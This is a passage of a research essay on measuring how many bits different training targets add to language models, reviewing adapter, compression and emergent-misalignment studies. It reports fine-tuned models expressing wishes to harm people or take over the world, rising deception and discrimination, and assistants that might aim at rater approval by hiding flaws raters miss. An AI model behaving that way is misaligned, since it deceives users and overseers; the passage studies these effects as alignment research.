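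## Measuring description length in trained models

Researchers could also measure how many bits each target adds to a real language model. They would take one pretrained model and label the same prompts three times, once for each target. The prompts would have to include cases like the banking code, where the labels differ. For each set of labels, they would look for the smallest update that makes the model match the labels on, say, 90% of new cases of this kind, and count the bits in that update.

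Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, formally define the quantity that this experiment would estimate. Let θ be the parameters of the pretrained model, T a task and δ the required score. The task here would be to give the answers that one target recommends. Its complexity given the model is

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }

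This quantity is close to added description length, except that the program only has to reach a set score. The required score matters because one target could have the shorter program at 80% accuracy but the longer one at 95%. In practice, researchers can establish only upper bounds on it, as with Kolmogorov complexity.

### Low-rank adapters

Researchers often store a small update as a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by large matrices of parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

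W′ = W + AB

If W is a d × k matrix, then A is d × r and B is r × k, where r is the rank. At rank 1, A is a single column and B is a single row, so each entry of the update is the product of one number from A and one from B.

Suppose W is a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix. A rank-1 adapter then has 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 parameters. At 16 bits each, that is 163,840 bits, over 3,000 times the size of Carlsmith's 50-bit pointer. If goodness needed 50 bits and approval needed 40, this adapter could have room for either, and the experiment would give 163,840 bits for both.

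Most adapters are much larger. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, note that rank-1 adapters throughout Llama 3 8B have at least 3 million parameters, or 48 million bits. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a rank-32 adapter with 0.27 to 0.49% of a model's parameters can reproduce the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, even the lower figure is about 300 million bits.

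### Counting bits without writing out the parameters

Prequential coding measures an update through the data that produced it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model, the same prompts and the same training procedure, but only Alice has the labels. For each example:

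1. Alice encodes the label using the current model's prediction. If the model gives the label a probability of p, this takes −log₂ p bits.
2. Bob decodes the label with his copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on the example, so the copies stay identical.

Bob ends up with the trained model, although Alice never sent any parameters. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the model's losses on each example, measured just before the model trains on it. In practice, researchers add up the loss on a whole block of examples before each update.

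Some of these bits describe labels that even the finished model can't predict. Donoway and colleagues subtract them to get the excess description length:

excess = (sum of losses before learning) − n × (final loss per example on new data)

where n is the number of training examples. The figures below are invented.

| Labels | Average loss before learning | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
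| 51 to 200 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 201 to 1,000 | 0.2 | 160 |
| Total | | 285 |

If the finished model has a loss of 0.15 bits per new example, encoding the labels with that model from the start would have taken 150 bits. The excess is 135 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this excess as the area between the curve and its final level on a graph of the loss during training.

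Excess description length subtracts the finished model's loss on new data, while the regret, a similar quantity defined in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), subtracts its loss on the training labels. Suppose a network memorises 1,000 coin flips. Alice sends about 1,000 bits, and the finished network predicts those flips perfectly, so the regret is about 1,000 bits. But the network can't predict new flips, which still take at least 1 bit each, so the excess description length is zero or less. The excess is more useful for comparing targets because it leaves out memorised ratings.

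Prequential coding is also closely related to the odds formula. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives approval a prior probability of 7/8 and goodness 1/8, and that the two give opposite answers on every test case. If the labels follow goodness, the first label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and the rest take none, because the learner has ruled out approval. If the labels follow approval, the first label takes 0.19 bits. The difference of 2.81 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the 7 to 1 prior odds. For a learner like this, training once on each set of labels and subtracting the totals would give exactly the difference in description length that simplicity arguments depend on.

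SGD may need hundreds of examples to learn something that a Bayesian learner would infer from one. The total description length then depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the order of the examples. If reshuffling the data changes the total by 30 bits, a ten-bit difference between two targets is weak evidence that one is simpler. But the total also reflects how quickly a real training procedure learns each target, which may influence the outcome of training more than the length of the shortest possible program does.

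### How small the updates can be

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured three open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They defined a program as a Python script plus the data it needs, and didn't count standard libraries toward its length. They tried programs containing an adapter, a compressed prompt, or compressed training data with instructions to retrain the model. The retraining program works much like Alice and Bob's scheme, because it uses the model to compress each batch before training on it.

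Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A 4,358-bit program, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point scale.

Reaching the highest scores sometimes took far more bits. SmolLM3, the smallest model, kept improving on the maths problems up to about 5 × 10^10 bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either SmolLM3 or Olmo3-7B. That post-training included training data for the tests, which could partly explain the change.

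The starting model therefore strongly affects comparisons between targets. Researchers who began with a finished assistant would mostly measure what its post-training had already made easy. An assistant trained to please raters might need only a very small update to reach the approval target, even if approval and goodness had been equally close before post-training.

Morris and colleagues got closer to the scale of a pointer with a method they call TinyLoRA. It breaks a weight matrix W into its main directions, which stay unchanged. It recombines those directions using a sum of fixed random matrices, and trains only the coefficient of each random matrix. Layers can share these coefficients, so a whole update can have a single trained parameter.

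Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters take 208 bits, about four times the 50-bit pointer. It is less clear how much the training improved the model, because Morris and colleagues give its accuracy before training as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table that takes its baselines from earlier work. The results on harder problems are more convincing. The model's average over six sets of maths problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion.

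The 208 bits don't include the random matrices, but a short program can generate them, and every target could use the same ones. But if researchers tried 1,000 sets for a target and kept the best, they would have to add about 10 bits to identify it. The choice of matrices resembles the choice of universal machine, because one set could happen to suit approval and another could suit goodness.

The kind of training signal also changes the result. With supervised training, in which the model copies worked solutions, it scored 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning with 120 parameters reached 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes a model absorb many details of the solutions that don't affect the score. A reward contains much less information, at most one bit for each right-or-wrong mark. Their run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts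 at each and three passes through the data, so the marks provided at most 90,000 bits. A comparison of the three targets would have to use the same kind of signal for each.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead uses TinyLoRA to prove generalization bounds. If a very short update scores well on the training problems, it will provably do nearly as well on new problems of the same kind. But the guarantee doesn't cover prompts unlike those in training, where the candidate targets usually favor different responses.

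These results make Carlsmith's picture of short pointers more plausible, because they show that a few hundred or a few thousand bits can redirect a large amount of existing ability. But they don't show that so few bits could specify any particular target, and the measurements are still coarse. In TinyLoRA, each extra parameter adds 16 bits, or 32 at the higher precision that Morris and colleagues found most efficient per bit in very small updates. Even a reliable difference of one parameter wouldn't establish which target has the shorter description, because each measurement is only an upper bound, and one bound may be much looser than the other.

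### Broad and narrow solutions in emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment address a related question without measuring description length. They test whether fine-tuning finds a broad solution or a narrow one when both fit the training data.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and then asked it about other subjects. The model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

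A narrow solution here is to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one is to behave maliciously in general. If the network already represents malicious characters, the broad solution may need only a pointer to one of them, while the narrow one might need the same pointer plus a condition restricting it to code. Simplicity would then favour the broad solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment.

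A single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause emergent misalignment, as Edward Turner and colleagues first showed in 2025. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the result in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. But a rank-1 adapter can hold tens of thousands of bits or more, so a narrow solution could fit in it too. The result therefore shows that the broad change is small compared with the model, but does not show whether it is smaller than the narrow one.

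Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, where the largest increase was in deception. They then compared versions of 12 open models trained on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds for each model. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. In the runs that showed the effect, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant.

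The models learned most of the narrow behaviour before misalignment appeared. If the broad solution were simply the easiest to reach, one might expect misalignment to appear along with the coding skill. But each evaluation had only 720 answers, so a small amount of misalignment could have gone undetected at the early checkpoints.

### Looking for a narrower solution

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a different solution by changing how the learning rate varied during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Raising it late in training could move the model from one solution to another.

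They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better-aligned answers to other questions. For each set of runs, they recorded the largest alignment advantage among such pairs. If a narrow solution had been easy to reach, some run should have learned the financial advice just as well while staying aligned elsewhere. The largest advantage was small and shrank as they added evaluation questions, which suggests much of it was noise. They found no strong run with similar or lower loss and better broad alignment. In most of their other combinations of model and data, broad misalignment also rose as training loss fell.

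This is some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently reaches a broad solution, but the search covered only a small part of what training could do. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues say they may not have reached meaningfully different solutions. They also used only LoRA. Varying the starting model or adding a direct penalty for broad changes would be a stronger test.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a penalty of this kind. They first found a few internal features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, while penalising any change in those features towards misalignment. Averaged over six subjects, misalignment outside the narrow task fell by 93%. Performance on the task fell by 4%, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7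 percentage points.

A much narrower solution therefore exists and performs almost as well, but reaching it takes an extra term in the training objective. Description length could be the reason, since the narrow behaviour may take more bits to describe. The broad features could also be easier for SGD to strengthen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't measure the length of either solution. When they continued training for much longer, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

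### Whether the misalignment is one shared thing

If training on different harmful datasets produced the same internal change, that would suggest it had found one short pointer each time. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the average activation differences associated with misaligned answers had very similar directions across models trained on different data, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* found similarities in the parameter updates too, and found that models with parameters partway between those of two misaligned models were coherent and broadly misaligned.

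Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the agreement depends on which datasets one compares. They took the directions from models trained on advice, on unusual tastes in art and music, and on code. They also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as code without changing the content.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
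| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and unusual tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Medical advice and unusual tastes as code | −0.12 |

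Removing a direction gave a similar result. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. So no single direction accounts for misalignment in all these models.

Li and colleagues also found that the misalignment was strongest on prompts similar to the training data. They measured similarity using the model's activations before any harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the trained model's answer averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell with distance.

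They take this as evidence against the view that the model switches to an evil persona, because telling a model to be evil gave an average correlation of only −0.08. But that average covers four different results, from −0.66 to 0.69, and in Olmo the instruction produced about the same pattern as the training. A persona account could also allow a character to become more likely in some contexts than in others. The correlation is better evidence against a complete switch than against any role for personas.

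Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that emergent misalignment arises because a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap. When training strengthens one feature, it also strengthens its neighbours, some of which may be harmful. This explanation doesn't rely on a character or a short description. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, which supports the explanation, though most of the misalignment remained.

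### Misalignment tied to a context

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tests whether training adds a condition that the data don't require. Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice, and every prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The models saw no harmless examples that could teach them to behave well without this instruction.

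The models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 12.2 to 22.8% of the time with the instruction and 0.0 to 1.0% of the time without it. The behaviour didn't depend entirely on the exact wording, since a paraphrase of the instruction still gave a rate of 11.2% in one model, compared with 21.8% for the original. The instruction controlled the behaviour less completely in models trained on financial advice, which gave misaligned answers 6 to 16% of the time without it and 21 to 40% with it.

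"Be malicious" fits Saxena's training data as well as "be malicious when the instruction is present", and it is shorter in English. A learner that strictly preferred the shortest English rule should have been malicious with or without the instruction. I think the result counts against simplicity arguments that drop a condition from the target because it takes more words to state. It doesn't rule out every simplicity prior, though. The instruction appeared in every training prompt, so the simplest change for the network may be one that works through its response to that instruction.

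### How much of the effect depends on measurement

Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by having a second language model score the trained model's answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and threshold rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but strange data and still got rates of 5.9% for unpopular tastes and 4.5% for toilet humour. A 5% rate after training on insecure code may therefore reflect the strangeness of the data more than its harmfulness.

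Comparisons of misalignment rates between models can be more reliable than the rates themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a further stage of training reduces emergent misalignment. When the cut-off for a misaligned answer varied from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale, the direction of the effect stayed the same in over 96% of 75 runs.

Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and later risky training failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were similar, the rapid, lasting recovery largely disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. They also found that sudden changes in the direction of the adapter, which earlier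 work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently match changes in behaviour.

Models with the same misalignment score can have learned different behaviours. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They express each change as a share of the possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25. Scores on the usual eight questions tracked the overall size of the change well. But among pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. On average, the models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination had risen by 0.18.

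Susceptibility also varied widely between models. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models in the study. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture may have reduced the adapters' effect. They found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

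### What the measurements imply for the three targets

The emergent misalignment results suggest that an assistant can have different targets in different contexts. If the effects of training on ratings also depend on context, a model could aim at approval when writing code, where raters miss many flaws, and at goodness when discussing a bereavement. This mixture has a longer description than either target alone, but SGD may still reach it easily. The model could also aim at approval in medicine or law if prompts in those fields resembled the coding tasks.

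Small updates can change behaviour on many subjects at once, and several of the features involved seem to represent kinds of character, which gives some support to the persona target. But an approval target or goodness could also be a small update that uses existing representations. Evidence that training reuses these representations doesn't favour one of the three targets unless it also shows that the others need more bits.

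The evidence is weakest on whether training selects goodness or approval. Insecure code without a warning resembles the silent answer in the banking example, but the models in these experiments copied examples or advice and weren't learning from a rater who could be mistaken. A rise in deception doesn't identify the target either, because a model might deceive users out of malicious character or because it expects a rater to reward the answer.

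None of these studies compares the description lengths of goodness, approval and persona under matched ratings. To do so, researchers would need the same prompts for all three targets, with the same number of disagreements between each pair and answers of similar length. They could then increase the size of the update a few bits at a time, repeat the training with different seeds and random matrices, and test the resulting models on subjects that didn't appear in training.

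Researchers would also need to train the same starting model on ordinary ratings and see which target it learns. Suppose approval needed 100 fewer bits in every run, but the model trained on ordinary ratings still reported the flaw in the banking code. The prediction from the measured lengths would then be wrong, either because the upper bounds were too loose or because something other than description length determined the outcome.
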